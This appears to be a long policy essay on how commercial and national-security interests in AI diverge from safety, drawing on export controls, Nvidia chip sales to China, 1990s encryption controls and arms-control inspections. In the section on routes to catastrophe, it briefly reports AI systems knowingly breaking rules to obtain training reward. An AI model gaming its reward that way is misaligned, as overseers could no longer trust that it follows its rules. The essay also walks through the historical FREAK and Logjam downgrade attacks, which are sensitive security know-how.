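# When commercial and national-security interests in AI conflict, whose interests serve safety

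## What companies and states want from AI, and how to judge whose wishes reduce risk

Private companies build most AI, and because it has military uses, governments have to decide how far those companies may sell, publish and deploy it. In a typical dispute, a company has trained a model that finds security flaws in software faster than skilled people can, and it wants to sell access worldwide. An intelligence agency wants the model withheld, partly because foreign rivals could use it and partly because the agency would like to exploit some of those flaws itself. Whose side should a third party take if it holds no shares in the company, serves no government and cares only about avoiding catastrophe, meaning harm on a national or global scale through AI?

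Even in this simple case, neither choice is clearly safer. Selling the tool widely equips criminals as well as the people who repair software. Keeping it secret denies it to criminals for a while, but hospitals and power companies keep running the flawed programs.

Merten (2025), in *The Commercial-National Security Dilemma*, names the conflict between states and firms over any good with both civilian and military uses. The state wants to have such goods and keep them from adversaries, while firms want to sell them without restrictions that their foreign competitors escape. Merten's main case is satellite imaging, which the United States opened to private industry in 1984 under strict rules and now regulates in a more balanced way. Merten concludes that good policy can advance both interests at once. That may well be right for satellite imaging, but it leaves open whether a policy that pleases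 both firms and agencies is also safe for everyone else.

### Weights, compute and export controls

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside a neural network. Training adjusts them until the model performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing. Anyone with the weights and enough compute, the processing power that mostly comes from advanced chips, can run the model.

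Many leading developers sell access to closed models, whose weights they keep on guarded servers. They can watch how customers use these models, add safeguards (training, filters and monitoring to stop the models from helping with dangerous tasks) and switch the models off if necessary. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Small firms and researchers can study it, adapt it and run it on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. But users can also train the safeguards away, and, as Bengio and colleagues stress, the developer cannot recall the copies.

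Export controls are laws that require a government licence before a technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) writes that AI export controls could cover chips, large computing clusters, and the weights of frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A government can also restrict the help its own citizens give foreign projects.

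### What each side stands to gain

A firm's commercial interest is what it gains in revenue, market share, reputation or freedom to operate, whatever reasons it gives. A state's national-security interest is what its security agencies gain in military advantage, intelligence, secrecy or denial of technology to rivals. Some analysts define national security more broadly. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), includes reliable control of AI systems and limits on their misuse alongside advantage over China, and acknowledges that these aims can conflict. The narrower definition has the merit of leaving open whether the agencies' wishes serve safety, which the broader one settles by definition.

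Both sides include actors with different interests. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, earns more when it can sell to more countries, and it has called export controls "misguided", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Cloud firms such as Amazon and Microsoft buy those chips and rent out their use, so they gain when chips stay plentiful at home. In 2025 this put them in conflict with Nvidia over the GAIN AI Act, a bill in the US Congress that would have required chip makers to meet American demand before shipping to countries under arms embargoes. Amazon, Microsoft and the model developer Anthropic, all large users of chips, backed the bill and Nvidia opposed it, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*.

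Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have to release quickly. CNAS estimates that within a few months of a leading model's release, a better closed model appears, along with a free open-weight model about as good as the original. Closed-model developers also have commercial reasons to guard their weights and to favour chip controls that slow Chinese competitors. Developers of open-weight models benefit when their models spread. Meta, which can pay for its AI work from its huge non-AI business, strongly opposed controls on weights when Winter-Levy surveyed the field in 2024.

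Defence and intelligence agencies want the best AI tools and want to keep them from rivals, but they do not always agree on how to do this. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's most powerful model while senior officials in the department that oversees the agency called the company a "supply chain risk". Commerce ministries both license and promote exports, and elected leaders must also consider growth and diplomacy. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) describes how White House adviser David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act, a bill led by Republican senator Jim Banks. The administration feared that the bill would undercut its plan to flood world markets with American chips. Firms do not always want to sell everything their government allows. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite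 US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping chips to China that Washington had approved.

### Three routes to catastrophe

The most familiar route is misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI model to cause mass harm, for instance by having it write code to attack a power grid or guide a novice towards a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues note that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop such a weapon.

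Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Working from evidence up to December 2025, the same experts judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities this would require. Evidence since then is more worrying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites recent incidents in which AI systems knowingly broke rules to get the reward that their training had taught them to seek. No catastrophe followed, but people worry about this kind of behaviour in more capable systems.

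The remaining route is conflict between states. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways competition over AI could start a war. Automated weapons shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. Governments cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, so two rivals may each believe they would win. And a state that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead may prefer to strike first. The three scholars find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over ordinary-looking data centres. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and they add that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, already a likely site of conflict. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines whether smaller wars could draw in the great powers, worsen terrorism or weaken control over AI.

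A single decision can reduce one risk and increase another. Denying chips to a rival may keep a dangerous tool from its army, but it may also persuade its government to act before it falls further behind.

### Why neither interest matches safety

Invented numbers can illustrate the gap. Suppose that releasing a certain model carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of harm, 40% of it in the developer's own country. The developer is worth $1 trillion and cannot lose more than that. Each party's expected loss is 0.1% of its worst loss. Suppose too that a precaution, such as a long testing delay, would remove the danger entirely, and that the developer would bear its whole cost, making it a cost to the home country too.

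| Who is counting | Worst loss | Expected loss | Worth paying $3 billion for the precaution? | Worth paying $6 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | $1 trillion | at most $1 billion | No | No |
| The home state | $4 trillion | $4 billion | Yes | No |
| The world | $10 trillion | $10 billion | Yes | Yes |

If the precaution costs $3 billion, the state has good reason to overrule the firm, and the third party in the opening example should side with the state. If it costs $6 billion, the firm and the state both prefer to skip it, which leaves the world worse off. Agreement between industry and government is therefore no evidence of safety.

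The firm's figure is so low because there is a limit to what it can lose. Lawyers call an injurer "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate all its victims, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that large firms can be judgment-proof too. Compulsory insurance is the standard remedy, since premiums turn a remote loss into a yearly cost. But insurance also has limits, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) observes that a penalty due after human extinction deters nobody, because no one will be alive to pay it. That paper instead proposes that the developer post a deposit before deployment and get it back only if the system proves safe.

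A firm may also take too much risk even when it is nowhere near bankruptcy, because other people bear part of the loss. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) formally models this for firms that deploy capable AI and may suffer a security breach. Society faces the same choice as the firm but weights losses (1 + e) times as heavily, where e stands for the harm to outsiders. In the illustration above, e would be 9 for the world and 3 for the home state.

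A $1 billion expected loss understates a developer's reasons for caution, because even a far smaller accident could drive away customers, damage its reputation and lead to expensive lawsuits. How much caution this adds depends on who the customers are. CNAS expects governments and businesses to demand safety more than consumers do, since consumers often cannot judge what they are buying and may not bear the harm themselves. A company that uses its best model only in-house has no outside customers to satisfy. Competition reduces caution, because a developer that delays for testing may lose its market to one that does not.

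The sum omits the state's wish for an advantage over rivals. A government that values a lead over China at more than $4 billion will accept the gamble, and may even press the firm to hurry. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race would weaken safety practice and regulation. But self-interest can also favour restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between racing and safety. If a state considers an AI catastrophe worse than losing the race, pausing becomes its best choice above a certain level of risk, however little it cares about foreigners. That level depends on the gap in capability between the two states. The model assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe from superintelligent AI, a contestable figure that strongly affects the result. Governments act on the risk their leaders believe in, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss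 superintelligence as science fiction, in which case they would see no reason to pause.

### Five questions for each case

Since neither interest can stand in for safety, each dispute needs its own examination. The same five questions apply to all of them:

1. What did each side want?
2. Does the reason it gave match its interest?
3. Which route to catastrophe did the decision affect, and did it raise or lower the risk?
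4. What would probably have happened had the other side prevailed?
5. How sure can one be?

Judging whose wishes reduce risk needs care, because almost everyone in these disputes appeals to national security. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world, while Anthropic argues that China must not build powerful AI first. Each argument suits the company that makes it. In 2017 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US intelligence officials that China had launched a crash programme to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer, which collects these examples, also has an interest, and discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic. Agencies deserve the same suspicion, because when officials keep a finding secret to protect the public, they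 also keep it from the agency's critics.

An argument may be true even if it serves the interests of whoever makes it. Winter-Levy calls some of the industry's opposition to export controls self-serving, but also fairly sets out the serious economic case behind it. A self-serving argument needs support from someone with nothing to gain. An argument deserves more trust from the start if the person making it stands to lose money or power by it.

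The fourth question is what alternatives were available. If a buyer could have found similar chips elsewhere, or another laboratory was about to publish a similar model, then a refusal achieved less than it seems. For open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues discuss this as "marginal risk", the risk that a release adds to what already exists. They also warn that small additions can add up, which weakens the defence that somebody else would have done it anyway.

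Even careful answers will be less conclusive than one would like. The cases are few, mostly American, and limited to disputes that became public, so they leave out any that a firm and an agency settled quietly. Sometimes there are no longer two sides to compare, as when a state owns part of the firm. Developers also keep much of the relevant evidence private, and agencies classify theirs.

The hardest problem is that a catastrophe that did not happen leaves almost no evidence of who prevented it. Suppose one policy carries a 0.1% chance of disaster each year and another carries a 0.2% chance. The chance of a decade without disaster is 99% under the first and 98% under the second, so ten years without one barely help to show which policy is safer. Observers have to judge by what they can check, such as who obtained a capability, whether the safeguards held, how soon rivals caught up and whether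 their governments kept talking.

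## Two earlier conflicts whose outcomes are known: encryption exports and weapons inspections

Most disputes over AI are too recent for anyone to know how they will turn out, but two disputes from the 1990s have known outcomes. In one, American software firms fought the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, over the right to sell strong encryption abroad. In the other, governments negotiated inspections for chemical and biological weapons and needed help from the companies whose factories would be inspected.

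### Why the NSA wanted exports kept weak

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, American law treated most encryption software as a munition, so a firm needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad, and the NSA advised on which licences to grant. In 1992 the agency reached an understanding with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that the government would quickly approve mass-market products with keys of no more than 40 bits.

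A key of n bits is a string of n ones and zeros, which gives 2^n possible keys. An eavesdropper with no cleverer method has to try them one by one, and every extra bit doubles the work. Here is how long the search would take on a machine that tries a trillion keys a second:

| Key length | Typical use in the 1990s | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Exported software | 1.1 × 10^12 | About 1 second |
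| 56 bits | DES, the US standard for civilian use | 7.2 × 10^16 | 20 hours |
| 80 bits | The Clipper chip | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38,000 years |
| 128 bits | Netscape's browser for American customers | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.1 × 10^19 years |

Nobody outside government had a machine that fast, but breaking a 40-bit key didn't require one. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, recovered the key to a session of the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, using the spare time of about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit test message in three and a half hours.

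The software firms were interested in sales, and they earned much of their revenue abroad, where customers could read about these feats in the newspapers and buy from Swiss, German or Israeli suppliers instead. Lotus tried a compromise in its Notes software. It gave foreign customers 64-bit keys but gave the NSA 24 of the bits, so the agency had to search for only the remaining 40 while anyone else had to search for all 64. Swedish officials who used Notes were displeased to learn of this from the press in 1997.

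The NSA wanted to keep reading foreign traffic in bulk, which is only possible if each message takes very little effort to break. Determined spies could already get strong encryption. The agency worried more about everyone else, including the many targets who would never install a special program but would use whatever encryption came with their computers.

### Clipper and the end of the controls

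In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a way to allow both strong encryption and wiretaps. The NSA had designed a telephone chip, Clipper, with an 80-bit cipher and a spare key for the government, an arrangement called key escrow. The manufacturer burned a unique key into each chip, and the government split a copy into two parts, which it stored with separate agencies in the Commerce and Treasury departments. When two people made a secure call, their phones agreed on a new key for that call. Each chip also transmitted a short block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the call key encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a court order could record the call, use the serial number to obtain both parts of the chip's key, decrypt the call key and listen.

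The receiving chip would not work unless this block passed a check, but the check was only 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. That was too slow for phone calls but practical for stored messages, and it let the user keep the NSA's strong cipher without giving the government a way to recover the key through escrow. Clipper also failed commercially. Foreign firms had no reason to buy a phone when the US government held copies of its keys, and Americans could buy equipment without escrow.

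In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, judged that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. The committee included software executives but also a former deputy director of the NSA, and most members had security clearances that let them hear the agencies' secret arguments. Its support is therefore stronger evidence for widespread encryption than anything the software firms said on their own behalf.

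The government retreated in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's looser controls, and it allowed exports of 56-bit encryption by firms that promised to add a way for the government to recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998, the same year a civil-liberties group spent less than $250,000 to build a machine that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. From January 2000 firms could export mass-market products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review.

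### How the weak modes came back in 2015

The export rules had also set a 512-bit limit for the public-key methods that a browser and a website use to agree on a secret key. Public keys must be much longer than 40-bit secret keys to give the same protection, because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every key. Engineers built both strong and "export-grade" modes into TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, so that American servers could talk to exported browsers. After 2000 no law required the weak modes, but many suppliers kept them to serve old customers.

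Researchers published two attacks on these leftovers in 2015. FREAK worked against RSA, a method whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number:

1. A browser asks a website for a strong RSA connection. An attacker between the two, for example on a shared wireless network, changes the request to ask for export-grade RSA.
2. The server still supports the old mode, so it sends a 512-bit key with a valid signature.
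3. The browser never asked for a weak key, but because of a programming bug it accepts this one and uses it to encrypt the secret for the session.
4. The attacker, who has already factored the 512-bit number, recovers the secret and takes over the connection.

Factoring the number took several hours, but servers rarely restarted and kept the same weak key until they did, so an attacker who factored it once could use the result for a long time. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reported that researchers had spent about $100 to crack the export-grade key of the NSA's own website. They could insert content into the site but got no access to the agency's internal network.

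Logjam exploited Diffie-Hellman, in which both sides start from a public prime p and a public number g. The server picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p (the remainder after dividing g^b by p). The browser picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p. Both can then compute g^(ab) mod p, but an eavesdropper would first have to work out a or b. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues pointed out in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that most of that work depends only on p. They spent a week preparing for one 512-bit prime, and could then break each connection that used it in about a minute. Two primes accounted for 92% of the vulnerable sites.

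The attacker still had to get a modern browser to use such a prime. As in FREAK, the attacker altered the browser's request on its way to the server, and the server answered with its 512-bit prime. The server signed that answer, but the signature did not cover which mode it had chosen, so the browser treated the message as ordinary Diffie-Hellman. This was a flaw in TLS itself, and browsers could block the attack only by rejecting short primes. Adrian and colleagues found that 8.4% of secure sites among the million most popular domains still supported the weak mode. The most common weak prime was added to the Apache web server's code in 2005, five years after the relaxation of the export rules that had made it necessary.

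Neither attack is known to have caused a disaster. An attacker had to intercept traffic, so Virus Bulletin thought FREAK better suited to states than to ordinary criminals. The NSA had wanted foreigners to use encryption that it could break, but fifteen years later, foreign intelligence services could use the weak encryption left over from that policy against American websites.

### Were the agencies' fears justified?

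The agencies' case deserves more consideration than cryptographers usually give it. Louis Freeh, then director of the FBI, repeatedly warned Congress that strong encryption would put drug traffickers and terrorists beyond the reach of wiretaps. The US courts' yearly wiretap figures for 2000 recorded 22 taps in which investigators encountered encryption, and it defeated none of them. The first four failures were reported in 2012. These counts exclude foreign intelligence and any taps that police never requested because they expected them to fail. By the middle of the 2010s, phones and messaging services encrypted data by default, and in 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock a dead terrorist's phone. Freeh's fear came true in part, but about fifteen years later than the agencies had suggested.

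The NSA, meanwhile, found other ways to obtain communications. Soghoian (2026) recalls in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described hacking, bulk collection of unencrypted traffic, and back doors in hardware and standards. The documents contained little about codebreaking itself. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a state could afford the preparatory work for a 1024-bit prime, and that choosing the right prime would let it read traffic on two-thirds of virtual private networks of a common type. They found the leaked documents consistent with the NSA having done so.

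The available evidence suggests that the firms' preference was safer. If the NSA had prevailed, banks, hospitals and power companies outside the United States would have gone online with keys that a hobbyist could soon break. It is fairly certain that 40-bit keys were too short. It is less certain that the full opening of exports in 2000 did little harm, because the intelligence that agencies failed to collect afterwards is classified or unknown.

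### Why firms and state agreed on secrecy in December 2026

The NSA and a new group of American firms have since faced another discovery about encryption, and this time they worked together to keep it secret. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. Post-quantum cryptography uses different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers.

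Three days earlier, the NSA had told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up the same move. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the agency's warning that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. Neither the agency nor the firms named the affected algorithms. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the algorithms probably include 256-bit elliptic curves, a public-key method used across much of the web.

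Their interests explain a good deal of this agreement. In the 1990s firms wanted to sell strong encryption, and the state restricted their sales abroad. An attack on encryption is hard to sell, since few buyers could openly admit to wanting one. Publishing it would also have endangered the AI companies' own servers, which need until 2027 to change over. The companies also depend on the government's goodwill. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models.

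Respectable security practice also favors telling those who can repair a flaw before telling the world. Anthropic seems to follow that rule even when no agency is pressing it. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of a standard cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. That month, Willison (2026) quoted a commenter who welcomed such public codebreaking because the world was still choosing new standards and could discard weak ones.

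The agreement did not extend to further research. VandeHei writes that in the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told officials how fast their models were progressing on the relevant mathematics. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared that China would steal the results. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report with anonymous sources, states that all three companies paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October. The agency was also considering security clearances for such work and a right to see important findings first. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing technology down and said its role was to protect the companies from foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

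The firms' reactions were mixed. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees what in this field, but the two companies' joint statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Software firms had made much the same argument in the 1990s about foreign encryption products.

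There is a good case for withholding the methods, because criminals can use an attack on the day they read about it, while a large organisation may need months to replace its cryptography. The case for not naming the algorithms is weaker. An organisation that cannot replace everything at once needs to know what to replace first, and attackers can read Valsorda's inference as easily as defenders can. But officially naming the algorithms would tell rival laboratories exactly which ones to attack with their models. The vagueness has already caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that on the same day the government issued an urgent call to upgrade and an assurance that there was no immediate and widespread threat, and that even experts struggled to judge the danger. Soghoian fears a rushed changeover that takes important systems down.

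The pause is the hardest part to defend on safety grounds. If foreign laboratories are close behind, it mostly delays the people who would warn the public. One of Reuters' sources put the delay at Anthropic at nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about 90 days. The pause makes more sense if spies are likely to steal whatever the companies find, but that depends on the companies' security, which outsiders cannot check.

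Outsiders also cannot tell whether the NSA already knew. Soghoian points out that if it knew about the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them, an orderly changeover could have begun years ago had it disclosed them. The government has a procedure for deciding when to reveal flaws it finds, but he thinks the procedure favours secrecy and probably does not cover the mathematics of encryption.

### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

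In the encryption dispute firms wanted freedom to sell, whereas in arms control governments asked companies to admit inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and provides for international inspections of civilian plants, because many ingredients of poison gas have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint ink and can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step.

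The American industry's main lobby, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, pressed the US Senate to ratify the treaty, which it might well have opposed. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside it, and the association estimated that staying out could cost its members $600 million a year in exports. But the industry had supported a ban since the 1980s, so trade was not its only reason. Chemical companies also wanted to avoid being implicated in chemical weapons. Iraq had gassed Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians with weapons made partly from Western chemicals, and in 1989 an American company, Alcolac, pleaded guilty to illegal exports of thiodiglycol.

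The industry also helped design the inspections. Its representatives met diplomats at a conference in Canberra in 1989, and companies opened plants for trial inspections. Negotiators included protections that such companies wanted. A plant is allowed to cover equipment or papers unrelated to the inspection, inspectors must protect confidential information, and checks are lighter for less dangerous chemicals.

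The US military had little to lose from the Chemical Weapons Convention because Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the country's chemical stockpile in 1985. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty. Even so, Congress allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national-security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples abroad for analysis. Arms-control specialists warned that other governments would claim the same exemptions.

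By July 2023 the treaty's members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes of agent. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, and in 2018 a Soviet-designed nerve agent poisoned people in Salisbury, England. Inspections of declared plants do not find what a government hides elsewhere, but they do make it harder to turn a civilian industry into a secret weapons programme. The companies' cooperation mattered for this.

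### Why the biological protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme in breach of it. From 1995 negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and factories, and to accept both routine visits and investigations of suspicious sites. In July 2001 the United States rejected the text, and the negotiations collapsed.

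American drug and biotechnology companies had lobbied hard against routine visits. They had reason to fear losing trade secrets. A company may spend years developing a strain of bacteria that produces a drug efficiently, and a visitor who took a few living cells could grow as many copies as a competitor wanted. Chemical companies had secrets to protect too, but a chemical sample does not reproduce. The drug companies also had less to lose if the talks failed, because they faced nothing like the chemical treaty's trade penalty.

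The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the conference that the protocol would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" without making cheating easier to detect. The national-security concern was that visits might reveal weak points in biodefence, the research that prepares a country for a biological attack. Six weeks later *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could produce germs, and planned to make a more potent form of anthrax. Officials considered this work defensive and lawful, but it gave them a motive for keeping visitors away that Mahley had not mentioned.

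His technical objection was still serious. A weapons maker can use the same fermenters as a vaccine maker, needs no large stockpile and can sterilise the equipment before visitors arrive. United Nations inspectors in Iraq had far stronger powers than the protocol offered, yet they needed four years to get the country to admit that it had made biological weapons. But European governments argued that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive.

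In this case, commercial and national-security interests both opposed the protocol, and together they defeated it. The protocol might not have made the world much safer, since it would probably have caught few determined cheats. But it would have opened some defence laboratories to outside scrutiny, which had some value. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The FBI later concluded that the sender worked at an army biodefence laboratory, though a scientific panel found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle the question.

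### What carries over to AI

AI developers resemble the drug companies more than the chemical ones. Their model weights, like a drug company's production strains, are valuable and easy to copy, so they will want strict limits on what any inspector can see. Agencies that use frontier models for secret work have the same reason to refuse visits as the biodefence laboratories had. If the chemical treaty is a guide, a future AI agreement might win companies over by letting them help design the inspections and by making them lose sales if they stay outside it.

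The encryption dispute is a less reliable guide. Its clearest practical lesson is that when a government requires weaknesses in a shared technology, suppliers may keep shipping them long after the rule is gone. But the 1990s controls failed largely because a competent programmer anywhere could write strong encryption from published mathematics. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, so export controls on the models themselves could stay effective for longer, though perhaps only by months if rivals are as close as Reuters' source suggested.

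The two technologies also differ in that encryption is mainly defensive. When a bank in Brazil adopts it, nobody else's accounts become easier to rob. Its main drawback is that it makes work harder for police and spies. A frontier model that finds flaws in software helps thieves as well as the bank's engineers.

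## Selling advanced AI chips to China

Training a frontier model takes at least tens of thousands of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. Since 2022 the US government has used this bottleneck to slow China's progress in AI, and Nvidia has lost sales as a result. Two presidents have pursued different policies, and the second has changed his several times. In 2026 the Chinese government held back many of the chips that the US had agreed to let Nvidia sell.

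### From the 2022 controls to worldwide caps

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, began to require a licence for sales to China of any chip that exceeded two limits. The first was on processing power, measured by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The result is now called total processing performance (TPP). BIS set the limit at 4,800, just below the TPP of Nvidia's A100. The second limit was on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because training spreads the work over thousands of them.

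A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits, so Nvidia slowed the A100's connections and sold it to China as the A800. It later slowed the H100 in the same way to make the H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 2,000 H800s to train the base of the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025. By then BIS had dropped the connection test, and Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20. The H20 computes slowly, which makes it poor for training, but its fast memory makes it good for running a finished model, because the chip must read the model's weights from memory repeatedly as the model generates an answer.

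| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Rule for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2.0 | Licence since October 2022 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 | No licence until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8.0 | BIS presumes refusal |

Banning shipments to one country encourages resale from its neighbours, so in January 2025, during its last full week in office, the Biden administration tried to ration chips worldwide through what became known as the diffusion rule. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Every other country, including India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland, was capped at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards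 the cap, and trusted cloud companies could apply to build more if they kept most of their compute at home or in allied countries. The rule also covered some model weights.

Nvidia attacked the rule, while Anthropic wanted the government to keep it and to shrink the exemption for small orders. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule would stifle innovation and insult dozens of friendly countries. No company had to comply with the country caps, so nobody knows whether they would have stopped resale.

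### Two reversals on sales to China

At first, the administration was stricter with China itself. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 chip to China, which amounted to a ban, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, officials promised to grant the licences. They linked the change to trade talks in which the United States wanted China's rare-earth magnets. In August the administration announced that it would take 15% of the proceeds from these sales. Fortune (2025) reported later that month that the government had not yet published a regulation to collect the money, and that Nvidia had booked no H20 sales to China that quarter.

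By then Beijing was discouraging its companies from buying the chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that America should sell China enough to get its developers addicted to American technology, and the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese leaders found this insulting. China's internet regulator had also summoned Nvidia to ask whether the H20 had hidden features for tracking it or switching it off.

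The larger reversal came after Trump met President Xi Jinping in October 2025. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Trump announced in December that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and pay the United States 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, measured by TPP. In January 2026 BIS established a procedure for reviewing applications case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6.5 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, limits that the H200 meets but Blackwell exceeds. Sellers had to show that the exports would not cause shortages for American customers, keep shipments to China below half of their US sales volume, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each chip had to enter the United States and incur a 25% tariff before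 going on to China. Charging an import tariff had a legal advantage because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Sales started slowly. A Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May BIS had cleared more than ten Chinese buyers, but MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reported that Beijing had not formally approved the imports. The first chips shipped in the quarter to 26 July, and The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reported that they made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue.

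Licensed sales reached $2.4 billion in the next quarter, and then Nvidia stopped shipping the chips to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported on 18 November that Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, had not given a reason or said whether the halt was permanent. About 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, though several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

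Licensed sales to China made up about 2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. If the tariff applied to the full price, the US government's share was roughly $600 million. That is a small sum for the Treasury, but it gave the government, which decides on licences, a financial reason to grant them.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

China gets advanced AI chips through smuggling as well as licensed sales. In 2025, researchers at CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records. In a typical scheme, a front company in a third country buys servers legally, then ships them to China with false papers.

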